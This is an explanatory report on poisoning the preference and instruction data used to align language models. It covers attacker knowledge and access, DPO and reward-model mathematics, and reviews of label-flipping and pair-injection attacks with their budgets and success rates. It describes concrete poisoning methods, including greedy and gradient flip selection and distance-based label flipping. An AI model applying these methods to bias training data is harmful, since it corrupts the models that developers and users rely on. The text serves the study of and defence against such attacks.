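# How much an attacker must know to bias the data that aligns language models

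## Where alignment data comes from and what an attacker might know

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. This matters for large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers rely on data to align them, or make them helpful, honest and safe. Much of that data comes from people the developer has never met, such as people who write web pages, freelancers paid to compare answers, and users who click a thumbs-up button.

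A serious attack may require inside information, above all the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Or an ordinary contributor may do about as well by following a simple rule, such as always voting for the answer that praises a certain company. To judge which is right, we first need to know what the data consists of, who can write to it, and what researchers mean when they call an attacker informed.

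### The three kinds of data

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the full training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued training on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, much of it mathematics, code and question answering.

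Commercial developers publish less, but they do name the kinds of sources they use. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to May 2026, material from partner companies, and user interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can upload files. Anyone who can publish a web page might therefore supply pretraining text, although developers discard duplicates and filter the rest for quality and safety.

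A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, teaches it to do so. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model still learns to predict the next token, but now from pairs of a request and a good response. This data comes from fewer suppliers than pretraining data, and they are closer to the developer. OpenAI and its vendors write examples, some with the help of experienced professionals, and OpenAI also uses other models to generate examples of instruction following, reasoning and coding. Ettinger and colleagues likewise used synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning. To bias this data, an outsider has to get examples into a public dataset that the developer reuses, work for a vendor, or influence the model that writes the synthetic examples.

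These first two stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of their base training, so a model may see examples written as a request and a response before instruction tuning begins.

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label recording which is better. The label often comes from a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes partnerships with data work platforms whose workers do "preference selection", among other tasks. Users can also contribute, because Anthropic may train on a chat when the user sends feedback on it, for instance through the thumbs buttons. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of its training signal comes from such clicks. Some pairs need no human judge, because developers can construct contrasting answers themselves.

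Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that human preferences are subjective, so a reviewer has no correct answer to check the labels against. The other two kinds of data share this weakness only in part. A reviewer can tell that a web page gives the wrong boiling point of water, but an annotator who prefers a curt answer to a friendly one may simply like curt answers.

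### How a preference becomes behaviour

The usual mathematics starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. The model supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ (written $y_w \succ y_l$) is

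$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_w)\big)}{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_w)\big)+\exp\big(r^*(x,y_l)\big)}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\exp$ is the exponential function and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

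Nobody observes $r^*$, so in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to estimate it. This reward model, $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answers well above the rejected ones. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly:

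$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the frozen copy. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the training objective penalizes this drift.

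*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model for a given reward $r$ takes each probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this round expresses the reward in terms of the model, as $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

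$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when the model is more likely than the frozen copy to give answer $y$, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Minimising this loss makes the language model favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the frozen copy does.

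The simplest attack is a label flip, which swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in these formulas and leaves the text of both answers unchanged. Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer 1 point higher. The correctly labeled pair then contributes a loss of 0.31 and the flipped pair a loss of 1.31, which training reduces by raising the worse answer's score relative to the better one's. DPO has no separate reward model, so the swap directly affects the language model's weights. The attacker can make the swap without knowing $\phi$ or $\theta$, though knowing them might help in choosing which pairs to swap.

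Some of the later training uses no votes that an attacker could corrupt. *OLMo-Detect* defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training in which a fixed rule-based checker replaces the reward model, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. This works only where a rule can judge the answer, which excludes qualities such as tone or political balance. Ettinger and colleagues ran this stage after instruction tuning and DPO, so preference pairs had already shaped the model.

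### Knowledge, access, budget and skill

Descriptions of attackers tend to conflate their knowledge, access, poison budget and skill. Attacker knowledge is what the attacker knows about the weights, the architecture (the network's layout), the training data, the training method and the filters. Attacker access is what the attacker can change, such as one vote, one label, a whole training example or a web page. The poison budget is how much poisoned data the attacker can place, as a count or as a share of the dataset. Skill is what the attacker can do with these, from clicking on the worse answer to running an optimisation over thousands of candidate examples.

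Access to the training data and knowledge of the model's weights are separate, and an attacker may have only one of them. An annotator who compares answers on a data platform for a developer whose model is secret has never seen the weights, but every label they submit may end up in the training set. A researcher who has downloaded a model with open weights can compute exactly how it would respond to any change in its data. However, the researcher cannot poison the dataset the developer will use next without a way to alter it.

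Security researchers have had ways to make this separation for some time. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers of classifiers, such as malware detectors, by four things: the input features they can read, what they know of the learning algorithm, the training examples they hold, and the features they can write. It treats budget, such as a maximum number of poisoned examples, as a separate constraint. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also treats an attacker's capabilities and knowledge as different dimensions in its taxonomy of attacks on predictive systems. Under capabilities it lists control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, the ability to query the model, and limits on control of labels.

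Neither scheme has a dimension for skill, but both should, because skill can partly substitute for knowledge. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) splits knowledge into the training data, the feature representation, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker who lacks the data can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, and plan the attack against that model. This gives the attacker approximate knowledge without having to steal it, but it takes engineering skill that the annotator in the example may lack.

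Other works combine the dimensions. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) has a heading for attacker knowledge but sorts attackers under it by their "level of access" to the victim's system. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) place attackers on one spectrum of "access and control", from full access to minimal interaction, with a grey middle. The annotator and the researcher would both fall in the middle, although each has something the other lacks. A reader told only that an attack was "grey-box" cannot tell which of them could have carried it out.

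### A ladder of attackers

The positions from which someone might try to bias a model run roughly from the best informed to the least.

| Attacker | What they know | What they can change | What limits their budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who controls training | Everything | Data, code and weights | Almost nothing |
| Person who knows the weights | Weights and architecture, perhaps not the data | Nothing, by that knowledge alone | Needs another way in |
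| Person with a copy of the dataset | The examples, and perhaps the filters | Nothing in the developer's own copy | Needs another way in |
| Annotator | The pairs they see and their instructions | Labels on those pairs, sometimes the text | The work they receive |
| Website owner | Whatever developers publish about crawling and filtering | Their own pages | What the crawler collects and the filters keep |
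| User who can only vote | The answers on their screen | Their votes | Accounts and time |

Attackers on higher rungs know more, but they don't necessarily have more access. Those on the second and third rungs know a great deal but can't change anything until they also take a position lower down. The dangerous attackers are therefore those who combine knowledge with access, such as an annotator who studies an open model at home, or a data vendor's employee who can both read and edit the dataset. According to Wu and colleagues, an attacker can also gain an annotator's access by registering with a crowdwork site, getting hired through an outsourcing firm, paying existing annotators, or planting malware that submits comparisons from someone else's device.

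An attacker can easily learn more about how a model was trained when its developer publishes everything. Ettinger and colleagues released the data mixes, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for their models, so any website owner can study what the team kept. This is knowledge of the pipeline, which is separate from knowledge of the weights. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) raises the worry that attackers could use such releases to get poisoned text past the filters, but leaves open how much the extra information would help. It also notes that an attacker could more easily saturate the web text of a language with few speakers online. A fixed number of pages makes up a larger share of the data in such a language, so the attacker needs a smaller budget and no knowledge of the model.

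Published data was also used for the previous model, so an attacker who wants to bias the next one has to assume that the developer will use similar sources and filters again. That is often a fair guess, but even a complete copy of the old dataset is still a surrogate for the new one.

### What "white-box" means

Researchers usually call an informed attacker "white-box" and an uninformed one "black-box", but the terms have no fixed meaning. Suciu and colleagues complained in 2018 that the literature had used "black-box" both for an attacker who knew the full set of features a classifier used and for one who saw only the raw data.

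*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture, weights and training data, and calls this knowledge typical for open models such as the Llama and DeepSeek families. This overstates what the attacker typically knows, since developers commonly release the weights of such models without the pretraining data.

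Wu and colleagues use "white-box" in two weaker senses. In their white-box model setting, the attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting values of the weights, so the attacker can train a similar model but not an exact copy. In their white-box data setting, the attacker knows the entire preference dataset. In their black-box data setting, the attacker knows only part of the dataset and can modify only that part. If attacks succeed less often in the black-box data setting, the cause could be that the attacker knows less of the dataset or that the attacker can modify less of it.

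In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call an attack white-box when it uses feedback from a model that the attacker has trained on the clean data. The attacker runs DPO on the unpoisoned pairs, scores each pair with the resulting model, and flips the preference labels on the highest-scoring ones. In practice this requires the clean dataset, the same base model or a similar one, and enough computing power for a full training run, which is much more than a downloaded set of weights. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) use the term most broadly in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, where the white-box attacker is the model's own builder.

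So a finding that white-box attacks beat black-box ones can't be interpreted without knowing what extra information the white-box attacker had, which may have been the network's architecture or the whole training run. Even attackers whom papers don't call white-box often know something useful. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack against it beforehand.

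### Backdoors, untriggered bias and retrieved text

The attacker's goal also affects how much access the attack needs. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word, while untriggered bias appears on ordinary inputs. Fendley and colleagues describe untriggered bias in backdoor terms, as an attack with an "identity trigger" that leaves the input unchanged.

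Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both untriggered bias and backdoors on preference data. For untriggered bias, they only flipped labels, which any annotator could do. For a backdoor, they also added a trigger to the end of the prompt, which annotators who only choose between two answers cannot do. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control of test inputs as well as training data, because someone has to give the finished model an input containing the trigger. A backdoored model looks normal to anyone who does not know the trigger, whereas any user or tester can see untriggered bias if they ask about the right subject.

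A backdoor's trigger can be a topic, such as a politician's name. Users will then supply the trigger themselves without knowing that it is one, and the attacker needs no access after training. The attack is technically a backdoor, but its victims would experience it as a plain bias about that politician.

Finally, text can influence a model's answers without being training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches the web or a document store when a user asks something and adds what it finds to the model's input. A misleading page can then distort the answer without changing the model's weights. The effect lasts as long as the system keeps finding the page and ends when the owner takes it down. Text used in training changes the weights, and its effect can outlast the page. A website owner may attempt both with the same article, so a chatbot that repeats a planted claim may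 have retrieved it rather than learned it in training. A first check is to ask the same question with search turned off.

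## What the mathematics says knowledge of the model is worth

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and 90 of them prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model fits these votes best when it gives A a 90% chance of winning. The gap $d$ between the scores of A and B then satisfies $\sigma(d)=0.9$, so $d=\ln(0.9/0.1)=\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

An attacker who flips 41 of A's votes leaves 49 for A and 51 for B. The fitted gap becomes $\ln(49/51)$, about −0.04, so B now ranks slightly higher. Forty flips would produce a tie. An attacker who can only add votes needs 81, because adding a vote for B doesn't take one from A. The attacker can work this out from the tally, without the reward model's weights. The tally only helps them decide when to stop, since an attacker who wants B to win will vote for B with or without it.

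Real preference datasets often have only one label per pair. A neural network can still learn from them because it represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and answers to different prompts share features. One label can therefore change the scores of answers the annotator never saw.

This makes some labels more useful to an attacker than others. Suppose a reward model has two features, length and politeness, and an attacker wants it to favour long answers. If a long answer lost to an equally polite short one, flipping that label pushes the model towards length alone. If the long answer was also ruder, the flip pushes the model towards rudeness too, and the attacker may need more flips to undo that. An attacker who knows the features can choose the first label over the second.

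### What one flip does to training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated the effect of a flip on DPO for a log-linear model, in which the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\psi(x,y')^\top\theta\big)}$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is the answer's fixed feature vector, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. This is roughly like training the last layer of a neural network and freezing the rest.

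For preference pair $i$, let $\delta_i=\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers. The denominator above is the same for both answers and cancels, so the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\ell_i(\theta)=-\log\sigma(m_i),\qquad m_i=\beta\,\delta_i^\top(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the weights of the frozen copy. The margin $m_i$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the frozen copy does. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. With the original label and the flipped label, the gradients are

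$$\nabla\ell_i=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\delta_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla\tilde\ell_i=+\beta\,\sigma(m_i)\,\delta_i$$

Each of these depends on the current weights through $m_i$. Their difference does not, because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$ for every $m$:

$$\nabla\tilde\ell_i-\nabla\ell_i=\beta\big[\sigma(m_i)+\sigma(-m_i)\big]\delta_i=\beta\,\delta_i$$

At a margin of 1, for example, the original label pulls the model towards the preferred answer with strength 0.27, and the flipped label pulls it the other way with strength 0.73. At a margin of 3 the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95, and in both cases they add up to 1.

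The attacker can therefore calculate what a flip does to the gradient without knowing $\theta$ at any point in training, but they need the features of both answers. In practice a neural network computes those features, so to know $\psi$ the attacker needs that network's weights or a good surrogate model. Yang and colleagues list white-box access to the feature map among their assumptions. An attacker who doesn't need the trained weights $\theta$ may therefore still need most of the model's weights.

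### Choosing flips to reach a target

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Training settles where the total gradient is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean dataset, evaluated at $\theta^\dagger$, and let $v_i=\beta\delta_i$ be the shift from flipping pair $i$. The attacker needs the smallest set of flips whose shifts cancel $g^\dagger$:

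$$\min_{f\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\,v_i=-g^\dagger$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $f_i=1$ means that the attacker flips pair $i$. To compute $g^\dagger$ they must add up the gradients of all the clean pairs, which takes the whole dataset as well as the features and training settings.

This is a sparse approximation problem, where the aim is to build a given vector from as few vectors as possible in a fixed set. It is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves every case. But the attacker can settle for an approximate answer, because the loss in this setting curves upwards by at least $c$ everywhere. If the flips leave a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ at the target, the trained weights end up within $\varepsilon/c$ of the target.

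Yang and colleagues offer two algorithms. Their lattice attack first lets the attacker flip each label any whole number of times, instead of at most once. The possible totals then form a regular grid of points, and standard algorithms can find a grid point near the target. A penalty on the number of flips discourages large values, and the attack finally cuts any that remain to 0 or 1. If the penalty is too high, the attack chooses too few flips, and no single penalty works for every dataset. The computation also grows quickly with the number of pairs.

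The greedy attack is much faster. It picks the pair whose shift lines up best with the gradient still to be cancelled, subtracts that shift, and repeats until it succeeds or uses up a budget of $K$ flips. It provably finds the right flips if the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. This condition is strict. On one artificial dataset of 200 vectors, the guarantee covered only attacks of up to three flips, although the algorithm still found most of the right flips well beyond that.

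On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from a small frozen language model, both algorithms recovered all seven flips in a planted attack. The lattice attack took 0.7 seconds and the greedy one about 0.14 milliseconds. But Yang and colleagues had made the target by choosing seven flips at random and adding up their shifts, so they knew it was reachable. In a related test, the retrained model was about as close to the intended one when the lattice attack chose the wrong flips as when it chose the right ones, which they attribute to the small dataset. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains by choosing labels well.

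The same algebra can prove that a target is out of reach. If no feature vector is longer than 1, a flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so hitting the target exactly takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. A sharper certificate uses the directions of the shifts. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. When $\|g^\dagger\|>\varepsilon$, no choice of $K$ flips can bring the remaining gradient down to $\varepsilon$ if

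$$\big(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon\big)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With $B=1$, 100 flips can cancel a gradient of length at most 10 if their shifts are perpendicular, and up to 100 if the shifts all point the same way. The same number of flips can therefore have a larger effect when the data is repetitive. The certificate holds however much the attacker knows, but it covers only the chosen target. An attacker who fails to reach that target may still produce a different model with much the same bias.

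### What the features save

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, by Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), derived upper and lower bounds on the smallest total label change an attack needs, for a linear reward model with fixed features. It predates the analysis by Yang and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first theoretical treatment of label flips on this kind of data. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues treated labels as probabilities that the attacker can adjust continuously. Under this treatment, two sets of label changes train the same reward model if their shifts add up to the same vector. When a dataset has more pairs than the model has features, many sets add up to the same vector, and an attacker who knows the features can look for the one that changes the labels least.

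This allows a rough estimate of how much knowing the features helps an attacker. Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, and used the features to find a version that flips fewer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 pairs, the new version needed 8% to 13% fewer flips, and the attack stayed about as strong or became stronger. On HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 pairs, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, but the increase in answer length was a fifth to a half smaller, so part of the reduction in flips came from weakening the attack. On a third dataset of 3,820 pairs, the method didn't reduce the number of flips, because the models had more features than there were training pairs.

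These savings are modest for an attacker who must first obtain the dataset and the model's features. On these figures, an attacker without the features could compensate with a budget at most about 45% larger. However, the baseline in this comparison is an attack that already selects its labels, so the comparison doesn't measure how much more budget an attacker would need if they chose labels carelessly.

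### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many new preference pairs an attacker would have to add to produce a chosen target model. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole environment, including the clean dataset, the reference model and the learning method. They also assumed that the attacker can write two answers with any feature difference, which would be very hard with thousands of features.

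For a linear reward model, followed by training with the usual penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, they proved an upper bound on the smallest number of added pairs, $\hat n$. When each example is a single answer to a prompt, it is

$$\hat n\le\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{\xi_{\max}}\right\rceil$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ holds the weights of a reward model that leads to the target, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and $\xi_{\max}$ is a constant of about 0.28. Take $\lambda$ and the length of $\omega^\dagger$ both to be 1. With no clean data, four poisoned pairs are enough. With 10,000 clean pairs the bound rises to about 72,000.

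That second number of pairs would certainly be enough, but the attacker may need far fewer. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the number an attacker needs is proportional to the size of the clean dataset, but only the upper bounds grow in that proportion. The attack used to derive the bound consists of identical copies of one pair, which a simple search for duplicates would catch.

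For DPO, Nika and colleagues proved an upper bound that likewise grows with the clean dataset, and also a lower bound:

$$\hat n\ge 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi_{\max}}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the tolerance around the target, and $\lambda$ now penalizes distance from the reference weights. The target has to lie further from those weights than the tolerance for the bound to be useful. It also subtracts the clean pairs, so it soon becomes empty. For a target at distance 10, with $\lambda=1$ and negligible tolerance, it comes to 360 minus the number of clean pairs. A developer with more than 360 clean pairs learns nothing from it. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than reward-model training does, but their comparison relies on this lower bound and so has little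 bearing on datasets of realistic size.

### A direction instead of a destination

An attacker who wants a chatbot to praise a certain company rarely aims for exact weights. Any model that favors the company more would do, and producing one requires much less knowledge than producing exact weights.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied people who vote to steer a model. They assumed that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features, that the developer pools everyone's labels, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. They proved that the trained model benefits or harms each person, on average, exactly as much as a lottery that picks one of each question's labellers at random and follows their choice. Nobody gains in such a lottery by voting for an answer they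 don't want.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that honest voting is the best strategy only in the limit where labels contain no random noise. With noisy labels, an annotator can gain by exaggerating a slight preference and voting for the same answer every time, which takes hardly any technical skill. Their formula also implies that, when all the pairs are equally common, the best use of a small budget is to flip the labels on the pairs whose outcome matters most to the attacker. The attacker can rank the pairs by reading the answers, without knowing the features or the weights.

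In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under two other methods of combining votes, both designed for annotators who disagree. Under one of them, a single annotator can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. That annotator would have to know the features and how the developer combines the votes, but not the trained weights.

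### What changes in a real neural network

Most of these results depend on fixed features, whereas developers usually let training change the features too. Yang and colleagues show that a flip then shifts the DPO gradient by

$$\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

which does depend on the current weights. The attacker could evaluate it at the target weights, but this means running a gradient calculation through the whole network for every pair. Even if the chosen flips cancelled the gradient there exactly, training could settle somewhere else. Kusaka and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with reward models: once the features can change, the result may depend on the starting weights and the training algorithm. Their length experiments did train entire language models, using the initial features as if they were fixed, so the simpler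 theory can still be a useful guide.

Knowing the weights may thus help an attacker more against a real network than against a log-linear model, but a calculated attack is no longer guaranteed to work. Assuming full knowledge is convenient for finding the worst case, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Nika and colleagues calculate how the required budget grows as the attacker knows less. Their lower bounds are for the best possible attack on a chosen target. If that attack takes 100 flips, the bounds don't show whether a careless one would take 110 or 10,000.

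## Experiments that compare informed attacks with simple ones

Only experiments can measure the gap between the best attack and a careless one. Researchers usually train the same model several times on the same data, let every attacker poison the same number of examples, and change only how the attacker chooses them. Informed attackers use a model to choose examples, while simple ones choose at random or by a rule, such as flipping the label whenever the shorter answer won. The result is the number of careless flips that have the same effect as one well-chosen flip.

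The main experiments on language models date from 2023 to 2025 and used models with about 7 billion weights, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. The exchange rates they found are not reliable estimates for today's models, but the experiments show which kinds of knowledge helped and which didn't.

### Gradients against distance rules

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their attacker has a single target, such as an answer, a product or a movement of a simulated robot. The attacker flips labels so that the reward model scores the target above other outcomes (a promotion attack) or below them (a demotion attack). The attack success rate is the share of those comparisons in which the reward model ranks the target as the attacker intended. To make the task as hard as they could, they promoted the outcome that scored lowest under a clean reward model and demoted the one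 that scored highest.

Their gradient attack treats each label as a dial that can turn part of the way. Let $\delta$ hold the dial settings, $R_\theta$ be the reward model, $c$ the target, and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ a sample of other outcomes. For a promotion attack, the attacker tries to raise

$$U(\delta)=R_\theta(c)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N R_\theta(x_i)$$

The dials affect $U$ only through the weights $\theta$ that training produces. The attacker therefore has to work out how the trained weights would move if a dial turned slightly:

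$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{d\,\nabla_\theta L}{d\delta}$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The attacker turns the dials in small steps that raise $U$, then flips the labels whose dials moved furthest, up to the budget. Because the attacker doesn't know the random weights from which the developer will start training, they repeat the calculation from several random starts and average the results.

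The alternative, which Wu and colleagues call rank-by-distance, needs no calculus. To promote a target outcome, the attacker finds the pairs whose losing outcome most resembles the target and flips their labels, so that outcomes like the target win. Wu and colleagues measured resemblance in three ways: by the distance between the raw inputs, by the distance between their embeddings (a neural network's features for those inputs), and by the difference between the scores that a clean reward model gives them. Only the raw-input version can be run without a trained reward model.

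Neither approach did better in every test. In three simulated robot tasks, with 1,250 preference pairs each, the best gradient attack did better than the best distance rule when the attacker could flip more than about 5% of the labels. At smaller budgets, the best distance rule did about as well. In one of the demotion tests, the distance rule succeeded nearly every time with 1% of labels flipped, and did better than the gradient attack. In three Atari games, where the reward model works from screen images, the two approaches had similar results on promotion, and distance rules did better in nearly all the demotion tests.

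On Amazon product ratings, with 4,500 training pairs, distance rules clearly beat gradient attacks on a neural reward model and reached 100% success by flipping 5% of the labels. When Wu and colleagues used a linear reward model instead, gradient attacks did slightly better, and the best attack had to flip 10% of the labels to reach 100%. Gradient attacks thus did best against small or linear reward models, which most resemble the models in the theory of label flips.

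The task often mattered more than the method. With 10% of labels flipped, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time in one robot task and just over half the time in the other two.

### How much the gradient attacker had to know

In the robot tasks, gradient attacks worked about as well when the attacker didn't know the reward model's architecture. Wu and colleagues conclude that precise knowledge of it is unnecessary, but their black-box attacker used a surrogate network that closely matched the target. Both networks had three layers, with 32 units in the middle of the target and 16 in the middle of the surrogate.

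The Atari results are stronger evidence because the extra information made the attack less effective. The most effective gradient attack compressed each image to 20 numbers with a standard statistical method and attacked a small surrogate network that used those numbers. It did much better than an attack on the features of an actual reward model trained on clean data.

A wrong assumption could also ruin an informed attack. One variant calculated its flips from a single network that the attacker had trained beforehand, instead of averaging over random starts. It almost never succeeded in the robot tasks, probably because the developer's network started from different random weights. But it worked better than averaging against the linear reward model for product ratings. An attacker who can't test an attack in advance would have trouble knowing which case applies.

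In the robot and Atari tasks, Wu and colleagues also gave the attacker only part of the dataset. The attack's success fell relatively slowly as that part shrank. The attacker also had fewer labels to choose from, so the drop caused by knowing less of the data may be even smaller.

The paper describes distance rules as needing no information about the model, and argues that they are a particular concern because the people who supply preferences could apply them. The version that compares raw inputs does work without that information. It was the best distance rule in two of the three robot tasks and in one Atari game, but the worst in another Atari game. On product ratings, comparing text embeddings from BERT, a public language model, worked better than comparing reward scores. An attacker without the reward model therefore often did no worse, but couldn't rely on this.

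### The 0.3% figure

The most quoted result comes from the language-model experiment, in which Wu and colleagues reached 100% success by flipping 0.3% of the labels. The dataset had about 30,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which was less harmful, so they flipped about 90 labels. The reward model started from LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

This experiment had one run, whereas the others each had five. It also didn't test the gradient attack, so it can't show whether a calculated attack would have beaten a rule on language data. The gradient attack was impractical at this size because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for 7 billion weights it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

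Both rules in this experiment relied on models. One ranked pairs by the scores of a reward model trained on the clean dataset, and the other used Llama embeddings. They performed about equally well, which helps a poorly equipped attacker, because downloading a public model to compute embeddings is much easier than training a reward model on the developer's data.

The attacker may not even have needed the embeddings. Wu and colleagues attribute the high success rate to repetition in the dataset, where a limited set of prompts and answers appears in many comparisons. Flipping some of the comparisons that contain answers identical or similar to the target is enough. An attacker could presumably find the identical ones with an ordinary text search.

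The attacker's goal was also narrow, to promote or demote one answer. Wu and colleagues checked whether promotion carried over from the reward model to the language model, using a randomly chosen target. Before the attack, the language model chose the target answer less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped. These effects are large for a few hundred flips, but they don't show that 90 flips could give a model a general political or commercial bias.

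### Choosing pairs by DPO score

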